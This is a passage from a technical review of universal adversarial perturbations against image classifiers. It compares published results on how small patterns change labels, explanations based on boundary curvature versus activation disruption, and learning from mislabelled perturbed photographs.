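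In all three cases with a universal perturbation, the photograph affected the network's response less than it would have if the responses to the photograph and the perturbation simply added together. This suggests that the perturbation suppresses the response to the photograph as well as adding its own. It can do this because the network's layers are nonlinear. For example, many networks set negative values inside a layer to zero, so a strong input that pushes a value below zero can erase a weaker input's contribution.

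However, ordinary photographs also suppress each other. Addition predicts the result fairly well for the lorikeet with the macaque and for the water tower with the rickshaw, but not for the wood rabbit pair. It also fails for the average of the 445 pairs in which one label survived. The higher correlation in those pairs averaged 0.74, from which addition predicts about 0.67 for the other photograph, but the actual average was 0.27. Two photographs at full strength can add up to values that no real photograph contains, which may explain part of this gap. Adversarial perturbations are unusual in that a pattern limited to 10 of the 255 steps can suppress a photograph that uses the whole range.

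The calculation assumes that La and Lb are uncorrelated. Zhang and colleagues say that their correlation is always close to zero because the inputs are independent. But a network may favour the same classes for many different inputs, and one of their own examples contradicts this claim. On AlexNet, the logits for the water tower with added noise had a correlation of 0.92 with those for the clean photograph and 0.56 with those for the noise alone. Both values are possible only if the correlation between the logits for the photograph and those for the noise is at least 0.19.

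A negative correlation between La and Lb could explain the lorikeet result without suppression. The correlation would have to be about −0.25 for the lorikeet and about −0.52 for the space shuttle. Correlations this far below zero seem unlikely for unrelated inputs, but someone with the networks could check them in a few minutes.

### Scale, outliers and causes

Doubling every logit in a vector can greatly raise the network's confidence but leaves the vector's correlations unchanged, so a high correlation with the perturbation can describe quite different effects. For the lorikeet photograph, the logits of the untargeted universal perturbation had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the sum. The clean photograph's highest logit is above 20, but the plotted logits of the sum run only from about −2 to 4. The perturbation mostly flattened the scores, and the network chose "Yorkshire terrier"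 with a confidence of 6.19%. With the targeted perturbation, the highest logit rose to around 150. Zhang and colleagues describe both cases as dominance, but only the targeted perturbation gave the network strong evidence for a class.

The plots also show that the perturbation's logits stayed below 100 when VGG19 processed it without the lorikeet. The "sea lion" response was therefore stronger when the perturbation was added to the photograph, even though the photograph contained no recognisable evidence for sea lions. This is another departure from simple addition, perhaps because the perturbation was trained for its effect on photographs.

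A single extreme logit can also produce most of a correlation. If the "sea lion" logit is 100 in two vectors of 1,000 logits, and the other 999 entries are unrelated random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the vectors is about 0.91. So a correlation of 0.95 doesn't prove that the whole vector follows the perturbation, even though it is computed over all 1,000 logits. Leaving out the target class, or correlating the logits' ranks instead of their values, would be a simple check.

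The photograph's low correlation is harder to explain this way. If only the "sea lion" logit changed, rising by 100, the photograph's correlation with the sum would still be about 0.30 in this example. To lower it to 0.06, the rise would have to be more than 500 times the standard deviation of the photograph's logits. The highest logit was about 150, so that standard deviation would have to be below 0.3, which is implausible for a photograph whose highest logit is above 20. The perturbation must have changed many of the other logits too.

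We know that the perturbation caused the change of label, because adding it is an experiment. The correlations don't show that it did so by making the network respond as it does to the pattern alone. In a later paper, *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) trained one universal perturbation to make a photograph's logits differ as much as possible from the clean ones, and a second to make them resemble those of the perturbation alone. If the resemblance were what fools the network, training for it directly should work at least as well. On ResNet-152, the second perturbation fooled the network on 80.2% of the photographs, against 90.2% for the first. It was also worse on three of the other four networks, and about equal on GoogLeNet. The resemblance may be partly a by-product of whatever makes the attack succeed.

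### More photographs and deeper layers

The original argument relies on a few displayed photographs, and all the examples in the main paper use the same one. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested an untargeted universal perturbation on VGG16 with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They averaged the logits of the perturbed images, and the classes with the highest averages were almost exactly those with the highest logits for the perturbation alone. Averaging makes such a match more likely, because the contributions of photographs from 1,000 different classes largely cancel out. But the labels of the individual images also suggest that the perturbation usually decides the label, since 90.1% of them became "brain coral".

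In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) tested VGG19 on 100 images. At each layer, they compared the network's response to the perturbed image with its responses to the clean image alone and the perturbation alone. They used cosine similarity, which is like a correlation but without subtracting the averages first. With a universal perturbation, the perturbed image was more similar to the clean image than to the perturbation only in the first few layers. In later layers, its similarity to the perturbation was around 0.75. With image-specific perturbations, that similarity stayed around 0 in every layer. This supports the contrast between the two kinds of perturbation better than the lorikeet example alone, although the same research group found it on the same network.

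Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, turned the activations in a layer into proportions that sum to 1 and calculated their entropy, which is low when a few activations account for most of the total. In a ResNet-50, clean and perturbed photographs produced similar entropy in the early layers, but in the deep layers the perturbed photographs produced clearly lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation alone. The other six networks in the study gave similar results. But two inputs can have the same entropy while activating quite different parts of a layer, because entropy only measures how concentrated the activity is.

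Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned each network on low-entropy versions of photographs with their correct labels. On average, the share of perturbed photographs labelled as the target class fell from 79.4% to 2.8%. The networks labelled 69.3% of perturbed photographs correctly, up from 12.6%, and lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy on clean ones. Whether the photograph or the perturbation decides the label therefore depends heavily on the network's weights, and fairly brief retraining can reverse the outcome.

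### Computing a perturbation from unrelated photographs

If photographs are just noise to a universal perturbation, it should hardly matter which ones an attacker uses to compute it. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2020 with proxy images from COCO, the similar Pascal VOC, and Places365, a collection of scenes. For each collection, they computed a targeted perturbation and tested it on ImageNet images. They used the capped loss introduced earlier, which compares the target's logit with its strongest competitor's, and averaged it over the proxy images. An image stops contributing once the target leads by 10 logits, so training can concentrate on images where the target is behind or leads by less.

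They tried two versions of this loss. The first raises the target logit and lowers its strongest competitor. The second adjusts only the target logit and uses the competitor just to measure the target's lead. They chose the second because lowering other classes might mix something besides the target's features into the pattern. With "sea lion" as the target, the second version had the higher plain fooling ratio on all five networks but the higher targeted fooling ratio on only two. On AlexNet, the first version had a targeted fooling ratio of 57.6%, about 8 percentage points higher than the second.

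The main results are targeted fooling ratios on ImageNet test images, averaged over eight target classes, including sea lion, barometer, fig and rock python.

| Images used to compute the perturbation | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| COCO | 47.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| Pascal VOC | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
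| Places365 | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

COCO and VOC did almost as well as ImageNet. They share some subjects with it, such as dogs and birds, but barometers and rock pythons are not typical subjects of either. The information about the target class must therefore come almost entirely from the network. For four networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the proxy datasets were again about as good as the original data, and on the two ResNets they were mostly slightly better.

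Some results differ greatly from the averages. For "fig" on VGG19, the targeted fooling ratio was 74.4% with ImageNet images, 51.6% with COCO and 24.3% with Places365. The plain fooling ratio stayed between 93% and 95%, so the Places365 perturbation still changed the label of almost every photograph, but only about a quarter were labelled "fig".

*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) repeated the comparison on ResNet-50, VGG16 and VGG19 with 20,000 images from each source. With a similar loss and eight targets, the average targeted fooling ratio was 78.09% for ImageNet and 78.37% for COCO. For untargeted perturbations, the result depended on the loss. With a loss based on the gap between the original class and its strongest competitor, the fooling ratio dropped from 88.25% for ImageNet to 77.50% for COCO. With a loss based on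 the cosine similarity of the logits, it barely changed, from 96.11% to 95.56%. Research on targeted universal attacks now normally assumes proxy images. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, for example, assumes the attacker has a public dataset that need not share the distribution or the labels of the victim's training data.

The number of images matters more than these results suggest. Zhang and colleagues also computed targeted perturbations for VGG16 from smaller samples:

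| Number of images | Targeted fooling ratio, ImageNet | Targeted fooling ratio, Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.01% | 0.72% |
| 100 | 78.72% | 53.1% |
| 1,000 | 81.59% | 81.72% |
| 10,000 | 82.32% | 81.60% |
| All | 82.61% | 83.52% |

The source of the images matters a great deal when only ten are used, but makes no real difference from 1,000 upwards. Ten ImageNet photographs were far more useful than ten photographs of places, possibly because ten scenes offer too little variety and the pattern adapts to those few backgrounds. This gap would be surprising if all photographs were interchangeable noise.

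Noise is a poor substitute for photographs, as the failures with white and Gaussian-noise backgrounds suggested. In their 2021 study on data-free perturbations, Zhang and colleagues trained untargeted attacks on artificial images. The average fooling ratio across five networks was 62.1% with flat images, 67.9% with Gaussian noise, and 84.1% with jigsaw-like images made of smooth pieces in varying sizes. So the training images don't need to show anything in particular, but they should have smooth areas and patterns at several scales, as photographs do.

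Pieces of a perturbation can even serve as its training images. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, noticed that DenseNet-121 labelled one of their untargeted perturbations "safe" as a whole but labelled enlarged pieces of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". They therefore added random noise to the unfinished perturbation, cut out pieces and trained it further on those. This gave an average fooling ratio of 89.95% on five networks. The result also shows that a pattern that appears to have one class may produce several others in its parts, which a single logit vector for the whole pattern can miss.

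Another result counts against the idea that images are merely noise. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack Supplementary Material*, computed untargeted perturbations from photographs of a single class. Perturbations computed from quilts alone fooled VGG16 on 91.8% of all test images, against 97.4% for those computed from photographs of every class. But the choice of class affected the label most images received. Training on quilts led to "candle", on pasta carbonara to "brain coral" and on accordions to "peacock". Repeated runs with the same training class mostly gave the same label. When an attacker chooses no target, the training photographs evidently help to determine which class the perturbation pushes images towards.

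### Photographs that keep their label

No universal perturbation works on every photograph. Zhang and colleagues examined one exception, a pineapple that VGG19 still labelled "pineapple" with 99.93% confidence after they added the targeted "sea lion" perturbation. The logits for the perturbed photograph had a correlation of 0.85 with those for the photograph alone and 0.28 with those for the perturbation alone. If they had been the sum of the two sets of logits, the correlation with the perturbation's would have been about 0.53. The photograph had therefore weakened the network's response to the perturbation, the reverse of the usual effect.

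They explain that the pineapple has unusually dominant features, and note that it also prevailed over a photograph of a jeep. But the lorikeet prevailed over the macaque, and the space shuttle over a bee, yet neither the lorikeet nor the space shuttle withstood a universal perturbation. A perturbation can therefore override a picture that prevails over another photograph.

Some photographs consistently resist perturbation. Zhang and colleagues (2021) computed five untargeted perturbations for VGG16 in separate runs and counted how many of the 50,000 validation images kept their label. Between 1,282 and 1,438 images did so under each perturbation, and any two perturbations had more than 1,000 of these images in common, where chance would give fewer than 50. The overlap between networks was smaller but still large. For example, 1,748 images resisted AlexNet's perturbation and 1,309 resisted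 VGG16's, and 658 resisted both, where chance would give about 46.

The resistant images tended to have many edges and repeated patterns. In their steganography paper, Zhang and colleagues found the same for whole classes, using a perturbation meant to make VGG19 label images "red panda". It worked on every image from the most vulnerable classes, such as plain white washbasins, but on only about 40% of those from the most resistant classes, which included peacocks with their patterned feathers. Inside the network, at the sixth convolutional layer, the similarity between clean photographs and the same photographs with a universal perturbation added was about 0.9 for those with a lot of fine detail and about 0 for those with little.

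## Why does one pattern move so many different images?

The logit comparisons show that a universal perturbation often outweighs the photograph, but they don't explain how one small pattern does this to thousands of different photographs. Researchers have offered two kinds of explanation. The first is based on the geometry of the boundaries between classes and involves patterns that raise the score of a particular class. According to the second, some patterns set off so much activity inside the network that little of the photograph's own signal survives, so these patterns needn't contain features of any class.

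### Boundaries that face the same way

An image with 150,528 pixel values is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The network divides this space into regions, each with one label. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest logit. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label follows the straight line from the image to the nearest boundary and meets it at a right angle.

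A random perturbation runs mostly parallel to the decision boundary. In d dimensions, typically only about 1/√d of its length points in any given direction, which here is about 1/388. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated in 2016 that random noise would need an ℓ2 norm of about 20,000 to change the label of most ImageNet photographs, ten times the limit they set for universal perturbations. If the boundaries near different photographs faced in unrelated directions, even the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise. Since much smaller ones work, the boundaries must face in related directions.

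"Universal adversarial perturbations" computed the smallest perturbation that changed CaffeNet's label for each of many photographs, and found that a small number of directions accounted for much of the variation among these perturbations. A random combination of the top 100 directions, with a norm of 2,000, changed the labels of nearly 38% of new photographs, against 10% for ordinary random noise. The perturbation produced by the paper's algorithm changed about 85%, so the shared orientation of the decision boundaries near different photographs explains only part of its success.

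### Boundaries that bend the same way

A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, worked out how much flat boundaries could explain. They proved that if every image is 1 unit from its nearest boundary, and the shortest routes to the boundaries all lie within m dimensions, there is a universal perturbation whose length grows with √m. Random noise needs a length that grows with √d, where d is the number of dimensions in the image. For a linear classifier, m is at most the number of classes minus one, so the universal perturbation can be very short. In deep networks m is typically larger than the number of classes, and the perturbations the proof guarantees are too large to explain the ones researchers find.

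Another problem is that adding a pattern can push images across a flat boundary between two classes from only one side. Images on the other side need the pattern's negative. The proof for flat boundaries counts an image as fooled if either the pattern or its negative works, but a universal perturbation has to use the same sign for every image.

Curvature removes both difficulties. Imagine an image 1 unit from the boundary and a pattern that moves it exactly sideways, parallel to the boundary at its nearest point. If the boundary is flat, the image never crosses it. If the boundary bends around the image like a circle of radius R, the image crosses after √(2R − 1) units, which is 3 units for a radius of 5 and about 10 units for a radius of 50. It also makes no difference whether the image moves left or right. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this positive curvature. If the boundaries near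 most images have positive curvature in the same direction, one pattern can carry most images across. They proved that if the curvature is at least κ along most directions in a space of m dimensions, there is a universal perturbation with a length of about

1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ.

The more sharply the boundaries bend, the smaller the perturbation can be.

They tested this on LeNet, a small network, with CIFAR-10 images. For each of 100 training images, they computed the Hessian at the nearest boundary point. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which show how the slope changes in each direction. They averaged these tables and kept the directions with the most positive curvature. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images, at a fifth of the size that random noise would have needed. This roughly matched their original algorithm, which needed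 at least 2,000 training images. Mixtures of the shortest routes to the boundary, which use only its orientation, fooled the network less often.

The original algorithm doesn't measure curvature, yet the perturbations it found for both LeNet and CaffeNet also lay along strongly curved directions. Curvature can also explain why one network has many dissimilar universal perturbations, since even a few dozen curved directions can be combined in infinitely many ways.

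The boundaries of many of these networks are made of flat pieces, so their exact curvature is either zero or undefined. Researchers estimate it by comparing slopes at nearby points, which amounts to smoothing the boundary. More importantly for the question of class features, the argument explains only why images leave their regions, not which class they enter, and a random mixture of curved directions need not contain any features of that class.

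### Directions linked to a class

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, adapted the method so that each direction is tied to a class. For "frog", it works as follows:

1. Take the images that the network labels as something other than "frog".
2. Move each one just far enough to reach the boundary with "frog".
3. At that point, compute the Hessian of the frog score minus the score of the image's original label.
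4. Average the Hessians over all the images and extract the directions with the most positive and most negative curvature.

They then added one direction at a time to images, in increasing amounts and with both signs, and plotted the frog score. Adding a positively curved direction raised the score whatever the image showed. The network classified a deer as a frog once the image had a faint pattern of diamond-shaped stripes added to it. Adding a negatively curved direction made the network stop classifying frogs as frogs. Flat directions had almost no effect over a wide range of amounts. The same held for other classes and for all four combinations of network and dataset in this part of the study.

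The curves are roughly symmetrical, so subtracting the frog pattern raises the frog score about as much as adding it, which couldn't happen if the score were linear. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn to ignore the pattern's sign because contrast often reverses in nature without changing the class. A bird against a blue sky, for example, may be black or white. Networks trained on handwritten digits may be an exception, because the digits in the standard dataset always have the same contrast.

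These directions nearly fit Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a feature, which is any number computed from an image that helps predict its label. Because of the symmetry, though, the number that helps predict the label is the pattern's strength, regardless of sign.

### Why a blank image should move too

The score curves for different images also have almost the same shape. They are merely shifted up or down. Jetley and colleagues express this as

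F(x) ≈ G(a) + H(rest of x).

Here F is the score of one class, such as "frog", and a is the amount of the frog pattern already in the image x. To find a, one multiplies each pixel value by the matching value of the pattern, scaled to length 1, and adds up the results. H is the contribution of everything else in the image. Adding s units of the pattern changes a and nothing else, so the score changes by

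F(x + s·d) − F(x) ≈ G(a + s) − G(a),

where d is the pattern. H has cancelled out. The photograph's subject, background and colours affect the change only through the single number a.

A blank image also has a value of a, so its frog score must change too. Suppose G(a) = 0.1a² and we add 10 units of the pattern. An image with a = 0 gains 10 points, one with a = 1 gains 12, and one with a = −1 gains 8. Jetley and colleagues subtract the average training image from every picture, so a blank canvas in those average colours has a = 0 and would gain 10 points, as much as a typical photograph.

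If the additive form holds, a successful blank-image test adds little to the results from photographs, because both results follow from the same regularity. The additive form also fits the invented example with the doormat and the sea lion, where the same gain was enough on a blank image but not on a photograph.

The form is only approximate, and Jetley and colleagues claim it only for some directions. They plotted the score curves for networks that classify small images. The lorikeet example on VGG19 fits simple addition only if the photograph already contained much of the pattern.

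### Classifying and failing along the same directions

If networks use these directions to recognise classes, they should still classify well when everything else is removed from the images. Jetley and colleagues tested this by projecting the training and test images onto the most curved directions for every class, which keeps only the part of each image that those directions can reproduce. They then measured the accuracy of several networks.

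In many cases, relatively few directions preserved most of the accuracy, and it hardly mattered whether their curvature was positive or negative. The flattest directions were far less useful. The most curved directions gave nearly the same accuracy on test images as on training images, as features of the data should, so the networks had not just memorised quirks of the training set.

In three attacks, including the original universal one, the directions most useful for classification also contained most of the adversarial perturbation. When Jetley and colleagues confined an image-specific attack to one set of directions at a time, it succeeded with small changes only when that set was useful for classification. They conclude that the directions networks use to classify images are also the ones that make them vulnerable, so suppressing the response to these directions must reduce accuracy.

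They illustrated the drawback with AlexNet and 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Before classification, they shrank each image and then enlarged it, which removes fine detail, including part of an image-specific perturbation.

| Width after shrinking | Accuracy on clean images | Labels changed by the perturbations | Labels changed at ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
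| 200 pixels | 55.80% | 32.75% | 97.65% |
| 150 pixels | 53.50% | 35.55% | 95.65% |
| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 41.65% | 88.30% |

Shrinking seems to be a good defence only if the attacker doesn't enlarge the perturbations. Even when the perturbations were ten times their original size, their average norm was at most about 640, compared with about 26,000 for the images.

The projection result is a little less striking than it sounds, because the directions are counted per class. With 100 classes, 20 directions per class can add up to 2,000 of the 3,072 dimensions in a CIFAR-100 image. The useful directions also tend to contain much of the image. In a related test, the sets of directions that were easiest to attack preserved most of the image's norm. Some of the accuracy may have survived because most of the image did. Comparing the curved directions with directions chosen only to preserve the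 image would show how much of the accuracy this explains.

The conclusion about accuracy also seems too strong when applied to retraining. Fine-tuning by Sun and colleagues made networks far more resistant to universal perturbations with little loss of accuracy. Retraining can apparently change how a network uses its directions without removing them.

### Is curvature necessary?

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues agreed with Jetley and colleagues that universal perturbations behave like features of a class, but disagreed about why. They wrote that Jetley and colleagues think the pattern behaves like a feature by exploiting directions in which the decision boundary curves strongly. Zhang and colleagues think the pattern contains strong class features that survive on almost any background. Because this explanation does not depend on the shape of the boundary, they computed their perturbations with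 PGD, which uses only gradients, instead of a method based on finding the nearest boundary.

Curvature could still matter even though PGD works without measuring it, because the original universal algorithm also found curved directions without measuring curvature. But when Jetley and colleagues replaced the curved directions with the main directions shared by many image-specific perturbations, which can be found using only first derivatives, the projection results were much the same. The boundary seems to bend most in largely the same directions in which the scores change fastest, so curvature may be a good way to find the directions that matter without being the reason they matter.

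Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, pose a more direct challenge. They removed the nonlinear activation functions from a trained network and replaced each step that takes a maximum with an average. What remains is a linear classifier with one weight vector u per class. For each class j, they computed

perturbation = ε · sign( average of the other classes' u − u of class j ).

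Computing these perturbations requires no images and no optimisation. On five ImageNet networks, with changes of at most 10/255, they had fooling ratios of 34% to 52%, while random perturbations reached 8% to 10%. Gupta and colleagues also fitted flat surfaces to 81 class boundaries of a network trained on handwritten digits. For 38 of them, the flat surface accounted for at least 90% of the variation.

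Each of these perturbations has to move only one class, however, so the problem of images on opposite sides of a flat boundary doesn't arise. The attacker must also know which class a photograph belongs to. The linear network's perturbations fooled VGG16 only 46.00% of the time, compared with 96.23% for a version that used the real network's gradient at each image. Flat boundaries can explain a fair part of the effect, but probably not the very high fooling ratios of the best universal perturbations.

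Reversing the sign of a perturbation trained with PGD would be a simple further test. The reversed perturbation should push images towards the same class if the original works mainly through positive curvature, and away from that class if it works by adding roughly linear evidence.

### Patterns that drown out the photograph

All of these explanations allow a pattern to be tied to a class. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, built universal perturbations on a different idea. They used no images, no labels and no target class. Starting from random values, they fed the pattern alone into the network and adjusted it to minimise

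−log( l₁ · l₂ · … · l_K ),

where each l is the average activation of one convolutional layer. The loss falls when activity rises in every layer at once. They reasoned that if the pattern makes many of a layer's filters respond for no good reason, the next layer receives misleading input, and by the last layer the network can no longer tell what the photograph shows.

Later methods kept the general idea but changed what they excite. *TRM-UAP*, by Liu, Feng and colleagues, increases positive activations relative to negative ones, mostly in the earlier layers, which respond to general features such as edges and textures. For ResNet-152, it uses positive activations from only about the first 30% of the layers. It also places the pattern on artificial images during training.

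Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, start from the weights instead. Each linear layer amplifies some inputs more than others, and the direction it amplifies most can be calculated from its weights. The common nonlinear steps, such as setting negative values to zero, can't enlarge a difference between two inputs. Yan and Tian therefore look for a pattern whose effect at every layer aligns as closely as possible with the direction that layer amplifies most.

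The table gives the fooling ratios of the three methods with changes of at most 10 of the 255 steps.

| What the method does | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excites all convolutional layers | 80.9% (CaffeNet) | 56.4% | 47.1% | 43.6% | – |
| Excites mostly early layers | 93.5% | 85.3% | 94.3% | 91.4% | 67.5% |
| Follows the most amplified directions | 94.0% | 60.4% | 93.4% | 92.3% | 65.5% |

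The objectives of these methods do not involve classes. Yan and Tian also made perturbations using only the first half of a network's layers. The fooling ratio was still 90.0% on AlexNet, 78.6% on VGG-19 and 67.1% on VGG-16. Evidently, much of the damage can happen before the network has combined its features into classes.

Mopuri and Garg tested their perturbations on networks with the same architecture but trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene instead of the ImageNet classes. The fooling ratio shifted by only 4 percentage points on VGG-16 and 6 on GoogLeNet. For the original universal perturbations, which depend on ImageNet photographs, it shifted by 19 and 25 points. Mopuri and Garg's perturbations had lower fooling ratios to begin with, but the shifts were also smaller in proportion. A pattern that relied on the features of one ImageNet class would probably lose more of its effect when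 the classes changed.

### Stripes and checkerboards

The simplest patterns can be made without a network. In a 2021 study of data-free perturbations, Zhang and colleagues added stripes or a checkerboard to photographs and measured the accuracy of eight ImageNet networks.

| Added pattern | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 67.3% |
| Horizontal stripes | 35.9% |
| Vertical stripes | 32.3% |
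| Checkerboard | 25.3% |

The checkerboard lowered accuracy more than the best attack it was compared with, which trains substitute networks on a small number of images and left accuracy at 31.2%. But the checkerboard's effect varied greatly between networks, with accuracy at 3.1% on VGG-19 and 50.5% on SENet. The changes to pixel values were also unusually large, up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 on a scale from 0 to 255.

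The checkerboard also harmed networks that do other tasks. It cut an object detector's standard precision score from 37.0% to 18.3%. In a network that labels every part of a picture, it reduced the overlap between predicted and true areas from 63.7% to 26.9%.

Nobody tuned the checkerboard to the features of a class, so its success shows that strong repetitive structure can be enough to fool a network. But it may still carry class evidence, because it could accidentally resemble ImageNet classes such as "window screen" and "chain mail", which Menn and colleagues found among the most common labels for pure noise. Accuracy only measures how many photographs lost the right label. We would need to know which labels replaced the right ones to tell whether the checkerboard acts like the features of a class.

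### Labels that no one chose

Untargeted perturbations send most images to a few dominant labels, and both explanations have to account for this. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that these labels occupy large regions of image space. Zhang and colleagues tested the guess in 2021 with a perturbation that made VGG16 label 90.1% of photographs "brain coral". If that class filled most of the space around photographs, other disturbances should produce the same label. But random noise that changed 42.7% of the labels moved only 0.1% of the photographs to "brain coral", the rate expected by chance. As noted earlier, training the perturbation on photographs of a single class could also change the dominant label, though the network's regions stay the same.

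This rules out the simplest version of the guess, in which the share of images a label receives depends only on the size of its region. A region could still be large in exactly the directions that universal perturbations use. Jetley and colleagues offer roughly this explanation. Certain directions lead towards certain classes, so an algorithm designed only to change labels will tend to pick one of those directions and send most images to its class.

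If the pattern drowns out most of the photograph, the network processes nearly the same signal each time and gives nearly the same answer, even if the pattern is only weak evidence for that answer. A dominant label is therefore consistent with both explanations.

The label "brain coral" comes up often. VGG19 classified four of the six perturbed photographs that Yan and Tian show as brain coral, and the label was among the ten most common for two quite different perturbations that Liu and colleagues tested on VGG16. Brain coral has a maze of winding grooves, so it may be the closest available label for a dense, repetitive texture. If so, the label comes from a real resemblance to brain coral, which the methods produced by accident.

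### Telling the two explanations apart

Targeted perturbations provide the clearest evidence that drowning out the image is not a complete explanation. Disruption alone would not let one pattern push a network towards "sea lion" and another towards "fig", so each pattern must add something that favours its target.

Judging by the size of the winning logit, only the targeted universal perturbation added strong evidence for a class to the lorikeet image. The untargeted one mostly removed evidence, as it would if it drowned out the image.

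Comparing pairs of photographs would be a sharper test. Suppose two photographs have frog scores of −5 and −1, and each contains equally little of the frog pattern. If the scores are additive and the pattern adds 8 points, the new scores are 3 and 7, still 4 points apart. If the pattern overrides the photographs, the gap almost disappears. The parallel score curves of Jetley and colleagues fit the first case, while the lorikeet's near-zero correlation with the perturbed logits on VGG19 fits the second. Both can be true, because the networks and perturbations were different, and a pattern may add to the scores while it is weak but suppress the photograph's effect on them once it is strong.

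Where in the network a pattern acts seems to matter too. Liu and colleagues made one perturbation for VGG16 by exciting the first 80% of the layers and another by exciting only the last 20%. The network labelled the first perturbation "theater curtain" on its own, and gave the same label to roughly 70% of the photographs perturbed with it. It labelled the second "obelisk" on its own, but the most common label for photographs perturbed with it was "brass", at roughly 35%. Both percentages are estimates from their charts.

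A likely reason is that a pattern that takes over the early layers replaces the photograph before the network has extracted much from it, so the later layers respond almost as if the pattern were alone. When a pattern acts late, the network has already extracted features from the photograph, and the label depends on both. Liu and colleagues say that the pattern's own label, "obelisk", no longer dominated in this case. It was no longer the most common label on photographs, but the pattern still influenced which wrong labels they received. "Obelisk" was the third most common, and five of the pattern's ten highest classes were among the ten most common labels, compared with only three for the early-layer pattern.

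The fine-tuning by Sun and colleagues suggests that targeted perturbations also depend partly on disruption. They made their low-entropy training photographs without computing any universal perturbation or choosing a target class, yet fine-tuning on them mostly stopped the targeted perturbations from working. If those perturbations had worked only by adding evidence for their target class, this training would probably have helped much less. But the altered photographs may have contained features of many classes by chance, so the network could also have learned to resist class evidence in general.

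## Can a new network learn the classes from perturbations added to mislabelled photographs?

The tests described so far measure how an already trained network responds to a perturbation. Learning from perturbations instead tests whether a new network can learn the real classes from them. The new network starts from random weights, so it may not develop the same quirks as the attacked one.

### A dog labelled "cat"

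Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment in 2019 with image-specific perturbations. Applied to a photograph of a dog, it works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Take a photograph of a dog from the training set and choose a target class, say "cat".
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the classifier label the photograph "cat".
4. Store the perturbed photograph with the label "cat". A person still sees a dog and would think the label is a mistake.
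5. Do the same with the other training photographs.
6. Train a new network, starting from random weights, on these pairs only.
7. Test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine, such as dogs, cats and frogs. The perturbations were small enough that, if spread evenly over the picture, they would change each colour value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

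The researchers chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, they drew a target at random for each photograph, so one dog might be labelled "cat" and the next "fish". In the fixed version, the target for each class was the next class on the list. If the list begins with dog, cat and frog, every dog is labelled "cat" and every cat "frog".

Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in 2026. The table shows the accuracy on ordinary test photographs in both studies.

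| Training set | CIFAR-10 (2019) | CIFAR-10 (2026) | Restricted ImageNet (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new networks learned something about the real classes. The replication almost matched the original result for random targets but was about 10 percentage points lower for fixed ones. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs, and got 55% for random targets and 44% for fixed ones.

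The ImageNet results are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. If the test set has the same proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would be right about 58% of the time. The training labels don't favour that answer, since random targets make all nine labels about equally common. Still, an accuracy of 64.4% is less impressive than a comparison with one-in-nine guessing suggests.

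### Why fixed targets are the harder test

When the targets are random, photographs of dogs get every label about equally often, so the visible dog doesn't help in training and only the perturbation reliably correlates with the label.

With fixed targets, a new network could fit the training labels perfectly from the visible shapes alone, by learning to call every dog a "cat" and every cat a "frog". It would do the same on ordinary photographs, where its accuracy would be close to 0%. To do better than guessing, it has to use the perturbations, even though the visible shapes predict the training labels equally well.

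Ilyas and colleagues also measured how often the CIFAR-10 network trained with fixed targets gave ordinary photographs the shifted label, as a network that had learned only the shapes would. It chose the shifted label 16.2% of the time and the correct label 43.7% of the time.

A control experiment used perturbations computed on a robust network, one trained on perturbed photographs with correct labels so that small perturbations seldom change its predictions. A new network trained on the resulting pictures with fixed targets gave ordinary photographs the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time. When the perturbations contained little that was useful, the new network learned the visible shapes instead.

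### Robust feature leakage

In the same control with random targets, a new network trained on the robust network's perturbations was right 25.2% of the time. Those perturbations should contain few non-robust features, so something else must have raised the new network's accuracy above the 10% expected by chance.

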